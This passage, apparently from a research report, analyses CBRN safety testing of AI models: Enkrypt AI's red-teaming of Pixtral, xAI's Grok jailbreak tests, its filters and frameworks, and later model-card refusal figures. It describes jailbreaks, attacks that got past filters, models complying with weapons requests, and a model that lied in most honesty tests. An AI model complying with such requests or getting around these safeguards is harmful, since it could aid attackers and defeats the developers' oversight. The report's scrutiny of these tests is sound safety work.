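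| Detailed CBRN findings | Pixtral-Large | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18 |

Claude 3 Sonnet is a different model from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and came out nearly a year earlier, in March 2024. Enkrypt AI's press release (2025) and Davies's Euronews article, *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*, both name Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The caption's reference to Claude 3 Sonnet is probably a mistake, because the text on the same page of the report also names 3.7. But if Enkrypt tested both versions, the 18 and the 40 may be comparisons with different models.

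If the 90% is an average for the two Pixtral models, the range of 18 to 40 times must come from differences among the rivals. Suppose instead that Pixtral-Large failed at 18 times the rivals' rate and Pixtral-12B at 40 times. Pixtral-12B would then have failed more than twice as often as Pixtral-Large. Since no model can fail on more than 100% of prompts, Pixtral-Large could have failed on at most 45%, and the two would average less than 75%.

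Enkrypt's use of a single ratio against both GPT-4o and Claude is odd in any case, because either the two models had exactly the same failure rate or Enkrypt combined their rates in a way it does not explain.

### Why the ratio is unstable

Even a perfectly documented ratio of this kind would be sensitive to small changes in the rival's results. Suppose a model fails on 40 of 100 prompts and a rival fails on 1, giving a ratio of 40. A second failure by the rival would halve the ratio to 20, although the first model would be exactly as unsafe as before and the gap between the two would only shrink from 39 percentage points to 38. If the rival failed on none of the prompts, there would be no ratio to report.

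Luck alone can produce differences of this size. In the invented example, suppose the rival would fail on 3% of such prompts in the long run. About a fifth of the time, it will fail on one or none in a batch of 100. The tester would then report that the first model is at least 40 times worse (infinitely worse if the rival had no failures), when the long-run figure is about 13.

The rival models Enkrypt tested were in this range. Pixtral-Large can have failed on at most 100% of prompts, so if it failed 18 times as often as the rivals, they failed on at most 5.6%, or 11 out of 200. A ratio of 40 lowers that limit to 5 out of 200. If Pixtral-Large failed on 90% of prompts, the rivals would have given about ten harmful answers at the lower ratio and four or five at the higher one. The difference between "18 times" and "40 times" could therefore depend on about half a dozen answers and how the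 evaluators scored them.

Scoring is a known weak point of such comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that a judge's mistakes can differ from one model to another. In their example, two systems each give harmful output half the time, and a judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. But the judge errs in different directions on the two, so it rates 60% of one system's answers harmful and 46% of the other's. They also cite a real case in which automatic judges often mistook a distinctive safe response from an older Claude model for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. They recommend that testers report the judge's accuracy on each model separately, which Enkrypt did not do.

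But these errors would have to be extraordinarily large to explain Enkrypt's finding. Doubling the rivals' failures from ten to twenty would halve the ratio, but would still leave a failure rate of 90% for one model and 10% for its rivals. The multiples of 18 and 40 therefore deserve little trust, but the Pixtral models probably were much easier to push into producing CBRN content under this attack.

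Enkrypt's later study found that the best-known rivals could also do very badly, depending on the attack. Kumar and colleagues tested ten models with 200 CBRN text prompts of their own, first as plain requests and then in two disguised forms. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to 27% of the plain requests and 84% of those in the most effective disguise. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the rate rose from 17% to 86%. Claude Opus 4 did best, but its rate still ranged from 2% to 28%. Mistral Small failed about 90% of the time whatever the attack, so Claude Opus 4 could look more than 40 times safer or only about three times safer, depending on the form of the prompts.

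Enkrypt's May report focuses on one family of attacks. If its staff first looked for an attack that worked on Pixtral and then tried it on GPT-4o and Claude, the comparison would favour those two models, which might be vulnerable to other attacks. Enkrypt does not explain how it chose the attack, so this is only a suspicion.

### What the answers were worth

Enkrypt described many of the Pixtral models' answers as highly detailed, and its test as a check for "graduate level" content, but it did not report that a chemist, biologist or nuclear engineer checked the answers. As with Grok 3's answers, the 90% score therefore does not show that the models could help anyone make a weapon.

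Kumar and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe even if it only repeated or paraphrased the dangerous content of the prompt, though they noted that such an answer added nothing of substance. That makes sense in a test of refusals, since a well-trained model should have declined, but the same answer would score zero in a test of uplift. The May report does not break down its harmful answers by type, so readers cannot tell how many only restated the prompt.

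An uplift test needs a different design. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) uses whole attack plans, including plans that a model has improved. Evaluators estimate the probability that each plan leads to the deployment of a weapon and the probability that it causes mass casualties, then compare the averages with thresholds drawn from records of real cases. For chemical weapons, the thresholds are 55% for deployment and 3% for mass casualties. Such estimates are bound to be rough, but they address the danger itself, whereas a model could answer all 200 of Enkrypt's prompts without changing either probability.

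There was some reason to expect low uplift from models of that generation. Kumar and colleagues cite studies by OpenAI and Anthropic which concluded that the models of the time increased someone's ability to create a biological threat at most marginally. Pixtral-12B was also small, and probably contained less knowledge than the models in those studies. But both companies were judging their own products, and their conclusion was about biological threats, which are probably harder to create than some chemical ones.

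### Adversarial prompts and ordinary use

Enkrypt wrote every prompt to provoke a failure, so the 68% and 90% figures don't measure the chance that an ordinary user of a Pixtral model would run into dangerous content. Ordinary requests, such as reading a restaurant bill or summarising a chart, don't involve these subjects.

An older Mistral model scored well under gentler test conditions. *Mistralai Mistral Large 2402*, a results page from the AI benchmarking industry group MLCommons, gives the model an overall safety rating of "Very Good", meaning it had fewer than half as many violations as a reference system. The benchmark includes a category for CBRN and explosive weapons, but it uses only text, and MLCommons designed it around "a naive or moderately knowledgeable user" who means harm. MLCommons tested a different model in a different way, so its rating doesn't rebut Enkrypt's findings,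 but it does show how much a safety score depends on what the tester assumes about the user.

Enkrypt's assumption seems to suit CBRN weapons better. A person who has decided to make a chemical weapon will not give up at the first refusal, and techniques for getting around refusals circulate widely. A developer should want to know how its model responds to someone who tries to get around its refusals. The 90% figure is a poor guide to everyday risk, but it gives a fairer idea of how much resistance a determined person would have met.

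The distinction may not have mattered much for at least some Mistral models. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, Mistral Small gave harmful answers to at least 89% of CBRN requests, even when the requests were plain.

### Enkrypt's commercial interest

Enkrypt AI sells products meant to address the kind of risks it reported. According to its *Newsroom*, the company launched a security product on 24 March 2025 for models that handle text, images and voice, about six weeks before publishing its report on the dangers of such models. The report recommends safety training based on red-teaming data, continuous automated testing, guardrails that adapt to context, and live monitoring. It ends with a short advertisement for a platform that "automatically detects, removes, and monitors threats".

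Enkrypt AI also tended to report its results as multiples. In January 2025 it announced that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model then in the news, was 11 times more likely to generate harmful content. A multiple grows as the comparison model's failure rate approaches zero, so it is usually the most dramatic number a tester can draw from a set of results, and it makes a good headline.

Enkrypt also chose to focus on two Mistral models, although its press release describes tests on "several multimodal models". In *Multimodal AI at Risk*, Enkrypt's chief technology officer, Harshangi (2025), wrote that the risks "aren't unique to Mistral". That may be true of the general technique, but in Enkrypt's own figures GPT-4o and Claude resisted nearly every CBRN prompt. Enkrypt has a commercial reason to make both points, since the comparison attracts the press and the general warning is relevant to customers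 who use other models.

Enkrypt's commercial interest is a good reason to distrust the choice of headline and the more excited prose. It is a weaker reason to think that Enkrypt invented or grossly miscounted hundreds of answers, because Mistral could have exposed that by running a similar test on its own model. Enkrypt also had business ties to Amazon, which hosted Pixtral-Large. It had joined Amazon's accelerator programme for AI start-ups in 2024, and AWS Marketplace lists its red-teaming and guardrail products. If those ties influenced the report at all, they would have pushed it towards leniency on Pixtral-Large.

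### The case for taking the report seriously

In May 2025, Enkrypt AI's tests were among the very few sources on how Pixtral handled weapons questions. Mistral had announced the models without a CBRN evaluation, and its terms of service barred outsiders from testing its security or moderation. Enkrypt's tests were flawed and the company had an interest in the results, but they were better than no tests, as long as readers kept those limits in mind.

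GPT-4o and Claude apparently faced the same prompts in Enkrypt's tests and mostly resisted them. Their low scores show that a developer could train or filter a model to resist this attack with the methods of the time, which also answers the objection that any model will misbehave if a tester tries hard enough. This is the report's most useful finding, and it remains valid despite the problems with the ratio.

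The finding also fits what Mistral had disclosed eight months earlier in the model card for Pixtral-12B, which was that the model had no moderation mechanisms. Such a model was unlikely to decline most of Enkrypt's prompts, so for Pixtral-12B, Enkrypt measured a weakness that Mistral had already admitted. The result for Pixtral-Large was more informative, because Mistral sold that model to businesses and Amazon offered it on Bedrock.

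Research from outside Enkrypt offers some support as well. *Evaluating Mistral 7B Instruct Jailbreak Vulnerabilities*, a paper in Montclair State University's repository, reports that 3,200 adversarial text prompts had an average success rate of 74.2% against another small Mistral model, substantially higher than against contemporary models. The study did not test Pixtral or use images, so it supports only the general claim that Mistral models have weak refusals.

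Chouldechova and colleagues exempt one use of red-teaming from their criticism. A red team can supply what they call an "existence proof", an example showing that a system is capable of some undesirable behaviour, without claiming how often it occurs. Enkrypt's report clearly provides one. Both Pixtral models complied with a chemical weapon request that any sensible developer would want them to refuse, and the report prints enough of their answers to show this, with the details blacked out.

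### The replies from Mistral and Amazon

Mistral's response addressed only child safety. A spokesperson told Euronews that the company "has a zero tolerance policy on child safety" and considered red-teaming for child abuse material essential. The spokesperson said Mistral was "partnering with Thorn", a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, on this work and would examine the report's results in detail.

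Mistral's spokesperson overstated what the partnership with Thorn was doing. Thorn told Euronews, as Davies reports, that it was not currently working with Mistral on any red-teaming, though the two were in discussions. Mistral had joined Thorn's effort to prevent AI-generated child abuse material the year before, and Mistral AI's *Child abuse prevention* page sets out the company's commitment to build and run its models on preventive principles.

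The spokesperson did not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. JikGuard's *Multimodal AI poses new safety risks, creates CSEM and weapons info* (2025), a copy of a ZDNET article, puts the CBRN finding ahead of the child-exploitation one but carries the same statement from Mistral, with nothing added about weapons. The omission therefore does not seem to be due to one reporter's editing. Mistral's promise to examine the results could be read as covering the whole report, but the company appears never to have published what it found or responded publicly to the CBRN finding.

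Mistral could have disputed the scoring, asked Enkrypt for the prompts, pointed out that nobody had tested for uplift, or announced a filter. Customers could have learned from any of these whether the company accepted the result. Because it stayed silent, Enkrypt's figures stand without a correction from the company that could most easily have checked them. The silence is not an admission, since companies often decline to argue with critical reports, and the child-exploitation finding was the more embarrassing one that day.

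Amazon's position is even less clear. The only sign of a response is a line in IT Edge News' *Enkrypt AI releases major safety report exposing novel multimodal attack*, which reports that AWS emphasised collaboration on safety measures to protect users but quotes nobody from Amazon. The article reads like a publicist's email printed unedited, and even includes the words "we think your readers will want to know", so the line may be Enkrypt's account of Amazon's view. The article does not mention any change to Pixtral-Large on Bedrock.

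Neither Mistral nor Amazon could have dealt with the problem alone. A filter on Mistral's own platform would not reach customers on Amazon Bedrock, and Amazon could filter or withdraw Pixtral-Large only on Bedrock. Neither company could change the copies that people had already downloaded.

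## July to December 2025: tests of Grok 4, xAI's filters and its safety framework

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, less than five months after users had reported getting chemical-weapons instructions from Grok 3. Over the next two days an independent safety tester asked the new model for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, among other dangerous subjects. The tester then posted an account online, leaving out the hazardous parts. Grok 4 had complied in all three weapons categories.

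The tester deliberately used nearly plain requests instead of the elaborate techniques that red teams use on models with strong refusals, and concluded that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards to get past. In several cases, the reasoning summary that xAI showed users described the request as dangerous or illegal just before Grok 4 answered it. The model could apparently recognise such requests, so the fault probably lay in how xAI had trained or instructed it to respond.

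The test was still one person's work over two days, with a handful of requests. The tester did not report how many times they tried each request, and no chemist or biologist checked the answers. The tester did not try more advanced biological-weapons requests, and thought the nuclear answer was probably the least serious result, since the average person cannot get the materials. Like the Grok 3 reports, the test is good evidence that the safeguards were weak, but it does little to show uplift.

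xAI's response is easier to follow than in February because the tester posted dated updates. By 15 July xAI had added what the tester called rudimentary keyword-based filters, which blocked some chemical, biological and self-harm queries. A keyword filter, which a company can build in a day or two, looks for particular words in a request but cannot judge the request's purpose. The tester found the filters inadequate because they stopped none of the approaches in the original test. On 16 July, after a short talk with a member of xAI's safety staff, the tester could see no further safeguards.

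### A missing model card and a late framework

xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported for Fortune. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 the company had joined other developers in promising to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments. It did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, wrote on X that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered whether the unpublished results would seem to call for extra safeguards. Six weeks later xAI published some results, and by its own account they did.

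xAI's updated safety framework, promised by May, was also late. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) still referred to a draft and urged xAI to bring it up to the level of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. The new version is dated 20 August, at least three months after xAI's own deadline. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, puts the delay at six months, counting from the Seoul commitments' deadline.

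### What xAI admitted in August

xAI published its August framework together with the first Grok model card. The framework applies to xAI's existing models, whereas the draft had covered only future ones.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) states that earlier generations of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity". This statement is the closest xAI came to confirming the February reports, although it does not mention chemical weapons. It is also hard to reconcile with the framework of the same date, which states that xAI's models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests" even without training data on safety.

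Grok 4's test results gave xAI more reason to worry about weapons than it had with Grok 3. With its safeguards removed, the model's API version scored 60% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 47% on finding mistakes in biology procedures, above the expert average on both. It scored 83% on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to chemical weapons. xAI did not test nuclear or radiological knowledge.

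Both biology scores were far above the example thresholds in the February draft, but they broke no rule because xAI had never settled on those figures. In August the company dropped the benchmark thresholds for weapons. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Zach Stein-Perlman calls this the biggest difference between the two documents, but accepts that such thresholds are unnecessary for biology and chemistry once a company concedes that its model has the knowledge and relies on safeguards to contain it. Safety then depends on how good the safeguards are.

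### How the August filters work

The new filters are AI models that monitor conversations for certain narrow topics and, when they detect one, return a brief message declining to answer. Unlike July's keyword filters, they can in principle detect a topic whatever words the user chooses. xAI wrote that it had deployed them "across all product surfaces" to cover biological weapons, because of Grok 4's strength in biology, and chemical weapons, because of its knowledge of chemistry.

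The topics come from five "critical steps" on the way to a weapon, at which xAI restricts its models from giving detailed information or substantial help:

- Planning, meaning ideas or plans for creating a dangerous pathogen or a chemical weapon.
- Circumvention of the controls on restricted biological supplies and on chemical or biological equipment.
- Materials, meaning how to acquire or produce pathogens and chemicals on official control lists.
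- Theory about what makes pathogens more dangerous.
- Methods, meaning certain laboratory procedures with pathogens.

xAI identified the steps with experts from the biosecurity group SecureBio, the think tank RAND, the American standards agency NIST, and EBRC, a consortium for engineering biology. The choice reflects a sensible idea about uplift. A person building a weapon has to get through every stage, so a developer can do a lot of good by withholding help at the hardest ones, and can leave the rest of biology and chemistry open to students and scientists.

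The filters supplement what xAI calls its basic refusal policy, under which it trains and instructs Grok to decline requests that show clear intent to commit a seriously harmful crime. The filters depend on the subject of a request instead. A curious person who asks how to produce a banned chemical has shown no criminal intent, so the policy may not apply, but the filters should still block the answer. xAI's weapons clause arguably misses this person too, because they are not developing anything. On paper, the August filters therefore made xAI's safeguards stricter than its contract.

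xAI applied no such filter to requests about nuclear and radiological weapons, relying instead on the system prompt, which tells Grok to decline them. It argued that governments keep the sensitive information out of its training data and the necessary materials out of private hands, so users could not put Grok's answers into practice. This judgement seems fair for a 2025 model, though Stein-Perlman objects that the same reasoning would imply that every future model is safe too.

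### The one-in-twenty threshold

xAI replaced the February benchmarks with one limit for weapons. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in a private biology and chemistry test, which xAI had built with SecureBio and which also included harmless questions.

The limit was a specific number, which the February draft had lacked, and it applied to the safeguards themselves. But xAI left out most of what an outsider would need to use it. As Stein-Perlman points out, xAI did not specify whether the limit applied under jailbreaks, which are messages designed to make a model ignore its safeguards, and did not report whether Grok 4 had met it. Nobody else can run the test because the questions are private. Stein-Perlman's deeper objection is that a fixed list of questions is a poor stand-in for people, who may find one jailbreak that works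 every time. A low average across all the other jailbreaks would then offer no protection.

The framework's one other threshold, for honesty, requires a model to lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that lied in 71.9% of cases. xAI argued that few people would use the model as a general assistant and that its dangerous capabilities were weaker than Grok 4's. The framework contains no such exception. Honesty has little to do with weapons, but the release suggests that xAI treated its thresholds as negotiable.

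### xAI's own figures

The model cards do contain results from a broader refusal test. For Grok 4, xAI wrote thousands of requests that showed clear intent to commit crimes, and had another model judge whether Grok refused them. It reused the test in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card*, *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* and *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (all 2025). The table gives the share of requests that each model answered when it should have refused.

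| Model and date of card | Plain request | Jailbreak in the user's message | Jailbreak in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, API (August) | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Grok 4, web (August) | 0% | 1% | Not tested |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (August) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (September) | 0% | 0% | 0–1% |
| Grok 4.1 (November) | 5–7% | 0–2% | 0–2% |

The November figures of 5% and 7% were the first to cover all six languages in which xAI had prepared the requests, so the rise does not necessarily mean that Grok got worse. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that its earlier results covered only the English requests. It is unknown whether Grok 4 was as strict in Arabic or Chinese as in English.

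Another odd-looking result is that Grok 4.1 answered fewer requests under attack than without one, probably because the two columns measure different things. xAI said the jailbreak test checked whether attacks made the model answer requests it would previously have refused, so requests it already answered without an attack would not count.

For weapons, the larger problem is that each figure is an average over many kinds of crime, and xAI published no separate rate for CBRN weapons. In September it listed twelve kinds, including CBRN weapons, child exploitation and ransomware. If each kind had the same number of requests, Grok could have answered 1 in 20 of the CBRN requests and refused everything else, and its overall rate would still have rounded to 0%.

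The first figures for the filters came in November, when xAI introduced what it called a "new and more robust" model for screening requests. Tested alone on plain requests for restricted knowledge, this filter missed 3% of those in biology and 0%, after rounding, of those in chemistry. When xAI added an attack meant to mislead the filter, the miss rate rose to 20% in biology and 12% in chemistry.

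The filter did well on plain requests, with results comfortably inside the 1-in-20 limit if xAI meant the limit for the filter alone, but its results under attack were well outside the limit. A request that gets past the filter still has to get past Grok's refusal training, so the complete system may do better than these numbers. But xAI did not publish a test of the complete system, or of the same weapons questions with the filter on and then off. Nor did it report how many harmless questions the filter blocked, which matters because a filter can miss few harmful requests by blocking too many harmless ones.

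*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compares this with what other developers disclosed. OpenAI and especially Anthropic had outlined how their filters worked and given decent evidence that they were robust, while Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing. When xAI published the Grok 4 card, it had not explained what it meant by "filters" or how good they were. The November figures gave a partial measure of how good they were.

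### Why an outside tester got a different result

Stein-Perlman tried Grok 4 in late August, within days of the model card. The model complied with a plain request for detailed instructions on a nerve agent, but the same request failed shortly afterwards. Stein-Perlman thought xAI was now filtering some words, and found that the model also sometimes refused on its own.

One request cannot disprove a rate measured on thousands, but this was about as obvious a chemical-weapons request as anyone could make, and a safeguard that works nearly all the time should have caught it. Stein-Perlman was puzzled and suggested that xAI might have tested with unrealistic requests that openly declare a wish to do harm. xAI's description supports this, since xAI chose requests "demonstrating clear intent". Those are the easiest to recognise, and a model can refuse all of them while still answering a question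 from someone who gives no reason.

That could explain why Grok's refusal training failed, but not why the filter did, since the filter was supposed to cover nerve agent production whatever the user's intent. More likely, the filter had not yet reached users. The system prompts that xAI later published suggest that it added instructions against misuse only in late August, and the filters may have been equally late. xAI had written in the card that its results were for the versions "now available to our customers", so if this is right, it published the card some days before customers had the safeguards described there.

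Grok 4's answers may also have depended on the product used. xAI tested the API and web versions separately, and Stein-Perlman does not say which one answered. xAI's own filters may not cover models hosted by partners. Microsoft's Azure catalogue page, *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning*, lists input filters among the model's safety techniques but advises customers to run their own evaluations before using it in production.

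It is also unclear whether the filters were running during xAI's refusal test of Grok 4. If they were, the 0% is a result for the model and filters together, and the nerve-agent answer is even harder to explain. xAI made clear in the later Grok 4.1 card that it had tested the underlying model and the filter separately, which is one of that card's improvements.

The July test is easier to reconcile with xAI's figures. It took place before xAI added its keyword filters and almost six weeks before it published the card, so both results can be correct. Together they suggest that xAI sold its most capable model for about six weeks with very weak safeguards against weapons requests, then improved them.

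### The criticism that xAI patched single failures

xAI had by now gone through a similar sequence three times. In February, July and August, someone outside the company reported or found that Grok would answer weapons requests, and soon afterwards some of those requests stopped working. In July the tester found that the fix did not reach the underlying problem. Stein-Perlman presumed the same of the August fix, since blocking a direct question is much easier than resisting an experienced or persistent user. xAI had not mentioned any red-teaming of its safeguards, and seemed to have no plan for noticing new attacks.

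xAI did not reply, according to a later copy of the post. The closest thing to a defence was the passage in its August framework about monitoring Grok on X. A better answer came with the November filter. xAI trained it on a mixture of real and artificial requests and used Grok to generate attacks on it systematically, which is what a company would do if it wanted to fix a whole class of failures. The miss rate of one in five under attack shows that the work was unfinished. By April 2026, in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company reported that outside evaluators had red-teamed the model's refusals.

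Stein-Perlman, one of xAI's harshest critics, regards misuse through a developer's own service as a fairly small problem, because attackers can turn to open-weight models or to rivals with weak safeguards. On this view, a developer only has to avoid being more helpful than those alternatives, and Grok's failures mattered only to the extent that Grok could help attackers more than they could. But xAI was advertising Grok 4 as its most advanced model and reporting that it outscored expert virologists, so its advantage may not have been small.

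### The framework of 30 December

xAI replaced the August document at the end of the year. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, dated 30 December, xAI (2025) kept the section on biological and chemical weapons almost word for word, including the critical steps, the filters and the 1-in-20 limit. Someone evidently edited the August file, because a footnote and a page number from it have ended up in the middle of a sentence about biology tests.

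Most of the changes since February had therefore already happened in August:

| | Draft of 20 February | 20 August | 30 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Future models only | xAI's models, such as Grok | xAI's models, such as Grok |
| Harm in focus | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Same as February | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage |
| Weapons threshold | Example benchmark scores, none final | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered | Same as August |
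| Users who may get answers | Vetted users, such as safety auditors | Vetted users, now including large business customers | Same as August |
| Information that is easy to find | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Named safeguards | Refusal training, circuit breakers, filters | Safety training, system prompts, filters | Same as August |

After February, xAI stopped mentioning circuit breakers, a technique for disrupting hazardous patterns inside a model, and did not explain why. It also weakened several promises. In February it wrote that it "would immediately notify" the police of an imminent catastrophe, but from August it wrote that it "may" do so if it decides this is warranted. The February pledge to have outside red teams attack Grok's safeguards has no real equivalent in December, when xAI mentioned red-teaming mainly as a way to spot incidents and as an industry practice. By December, however,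 xAI was describing filters it had built and measured, whereas the safeguards it described in February were possibilities for the future.

The December definition of harm now includes serious injuries, so it would more easily cover an attack like the one on the Tokyo subway, which injured far more people than it killed. But it is narrower on weapons, covering only "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one.

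### What California's law required

The new definition comes from SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the state enacted on 29 September 2025. xAI quoted the definition in a footnote and declared that its framework complied with the act.

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, these larger developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe their approach to ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model parameters, serious incidents and risks from using models internally. They must also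 publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and must not make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

The act does not specify thresholds, or require companies to train their models to refuse dangerous requests or to install filters. A developer could meet the requirement to publish by accurately describing weak safeguards.

SB 53 explains the December document far better than the Grok 3 reports do. xAI published it two days before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its additions closely match the law's requirements: references to national and international standards, annual reviews, checks before release, protection of model parameters, audits, monitoring for incidents, and a review of risks before extensive internal use. The parts on chemical-weapons requests, where a response to the reports would belong, hardly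 changed. Anthropic, a competitor, also published a compliance framework that month (*Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, 2025). xAI had taken no public position on the bill, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025).

xAI said it added the August filters because of Grok 4's knowledge of biology and chemistry. The law cannot explain them in the same way, because California had not yet passed it. The public failures probably added some urgency, since the keyword filters appeared within days of the July test, but xAI did not mention those failures in either framework.

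xAI's exception for easily available information also differs from the one in the law. AGORA's text excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. That would probably not cover a plan that Grok had put together from scattered public facts, whereas xAI's looser wording, unchanged since February, still might.

If xAI is a large developer under SB 53, the act's main effect on it was to make its framework, including the 1-in-20 limit, legally binding from January 2026. A release like that of Grok Code Fast 1 could then bring a penalty. Gallagher doubts that this will change much, since the maximum is $1 million per violation and no independent body checks whether a company has followed its framework. To check the weapons limit, such a body would first need to see xAI's private questions and know whether attacks count. In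 November, xAI found that its filter missed up to a fifth of restricted requests under attack, and six weeks later it repeated the limit without saying whether it covers attacks.

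## 2026: new tests of Grok and xAI's rewritten usage policy

xAI's December framework was only weeks old when LBC reported that Grok would still tell users how to make chemical weapons. The broadcaster's article has no date, but it mentions a statement that Prime Minister Keir Starmer made in Parliament "last Wednesday", after the regulator Ofcom had announced an investigation of X. That places it in January 2026, probably in the second half of the month.

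### The LBC investigation

LBC wrote that Grok had told it how to make the plant toxin ricin, the choking agent chlorine gas and the blister agent nitrogen mustard, and had given it information on harvesting and weaponising anthrax bacteria. The process took less than five minutes. When LBC tried the same with other popular chatbots, their safeguards stopped it.

When asked about anthrax, Grok answered that biosecurity rules restricted detailed production instructions, and it tended to steer such conversations towards safer topics. LBC found it "surprisingly easy" to get past this. Grok 4 had resisted less in July 2025, when it complied with nearly plain requests.

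LBC refers only to "the Grok chatbot". It doesn't name a version or say whether it used Grok's own site or app or the Grok inside X, so it is unclear which model LBC tested, whether xAI's filters were running, and which contract applied. LBC also doesn't say how many requests it made.

The experts' comments make this a better test than the Grok 3 reports, where nobody with relevant knowledge is known to have read the output. Experts confirmed to LBC that the ricin guidance could cause serious harm, including accidental poisoning of the person following it. RUSI's Lennie Phillips, who investigated Syria's chemical weapons for the international watchdog OPCW, had evidently seen some of the answers and told LBC that they included information on how people preparing such chemicals get caught. Benchmarks on chemistry knowledge don't measure that kind of uplift.

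The experts did not conclude that Grok could turn an ordinary person into a chemical attacker. Several stressed that easier learning doesn't give someone the skill or intent to carry out an attack. Alexander Ghionis, who studies AI and chemical weapons at the University of Sussex, thought that fluent, confident answers "can raise perceived feasibility much faster than real feasibility". If so, Grok might lead more people to attempt an attack without greatly increasing the number who succeed.

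The British government called the findings "deeply concerning" and said they suggested that "yet again xAI is failing to act responsibly". It had raised them with the company and expected "immediate, robust action". Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, told LBC he expected the law to eventually regulate how chatbots approach users' questions. Before publication, xAI and X answered LBC's request for comment only with an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies". xAI does not appear to have announced a fix for what LBC found.

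If LBC was using Grok 4.1, the newest model xAI had described by then, the result is unsurprising given xAI's own figures. In November, it had reported that its filter missed up to a fifth of restricted requests under attack. Someone with five minutes can try again after each refusal and needs only one approach to work. The finding does not show that Grok exceeded the framework's limit of answering 1 in 20 restricted questions, because that limit is a rate and LBC reported only its successful attempts.

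LBC's test suggests that Grok was easier for a beginner to get past than other chatbots, but it doesn't show that the others were safe. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco later got information on biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation. Their success rates reached 88%, and no model resisted completely. Cisco's researchers presumably had more skill and patience than LBC's reporters.

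### The Grok 4.20 card

xAI's next set of results came in April, in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). On the company's usual test of openly criminal requests, Grok 4.20 answered 0% of plain requests and 1% to 2% of those with a jailbreak in the user's message. As in 2025, these were averages over many kinds of crime, with no separate rate for CBRN weapons.

The card gives less information about the filter than the November card did. xAI wrote that the filter refused "almost all direct requests" for restricted chemical and biological knowledge, but it gave no figure for this or for how often attacks got past the filter. xAI said it wanted to make the filter more robust. Outside evaluators had tested an early version of the model's refusals, focusing on catastrophic risk, but the card does not include their results.

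xAI also ran an automated audit, in which a program builds detailed scenarios and presses the model to behave badly. The results, in another part of the card, are more revealing. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model cooperated with misuse of any kind.

| Scenario | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Tasks that the model carries out itself | 16% | 24% | 18% |
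| System prompt that encourages misuse | 16% | 20% | 32% |

Grok 4.1 cooperated in 33% of the audit's chat scenarios, though it had answered only 5% to 7% of plain requests in xAI's standard refusal test. The audit covered misuse in general, so the 33% figure is not specific to weapons. But the difference suggests that the standard test, which used single requests with obvious criminal intent, made Grok look considerably safer than it was in longer, more realistic exchanges. LBC's experience in January is more consistent with the audit's result than with the refusal test's.

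Grok 4.20 improved in chat but became easier to misuse through the system prompt. xAI described this as a side effect of training the model to follow system prompts more closely. The weakness matters most on the API, where business customers write their own system prompts. Those customers could apparently get a compliant model more easily in April 2026 than in November 2025.

Without safeguards, Grok 4.20 scored 90% on the test of knowledge related to chemical weapons, compared with 83% for Grok 4 and a human baseline of 43%.

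### The Grok 4.6 card

SpaceX announced on 2 February 2026 that it had acquired xAI (Berg, 2026, *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*). The company later traded as SpaceXAI, and then the name in its contracts changed to SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI.

Unlike the 2025 cards, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated 12 August and revised five days later, gives separate refusal rates for biological, chemical, and radiological and nuclear requests.

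| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology requests refused | 97.9% | 100% |
| Dangerous chemistry requests refused | 96.7% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear requests handled correctly | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Riskiest biology requests without malicious intent refused | 83.3% | 90.7% |
| Standard jailbreaks that succeeded, all subjects | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT jailbreaks that succeeded, all subjects | 1.5% | 3.9% |
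| Long, multi-turn attacks that succeeded, all subjects | Not reported | 1.0% |

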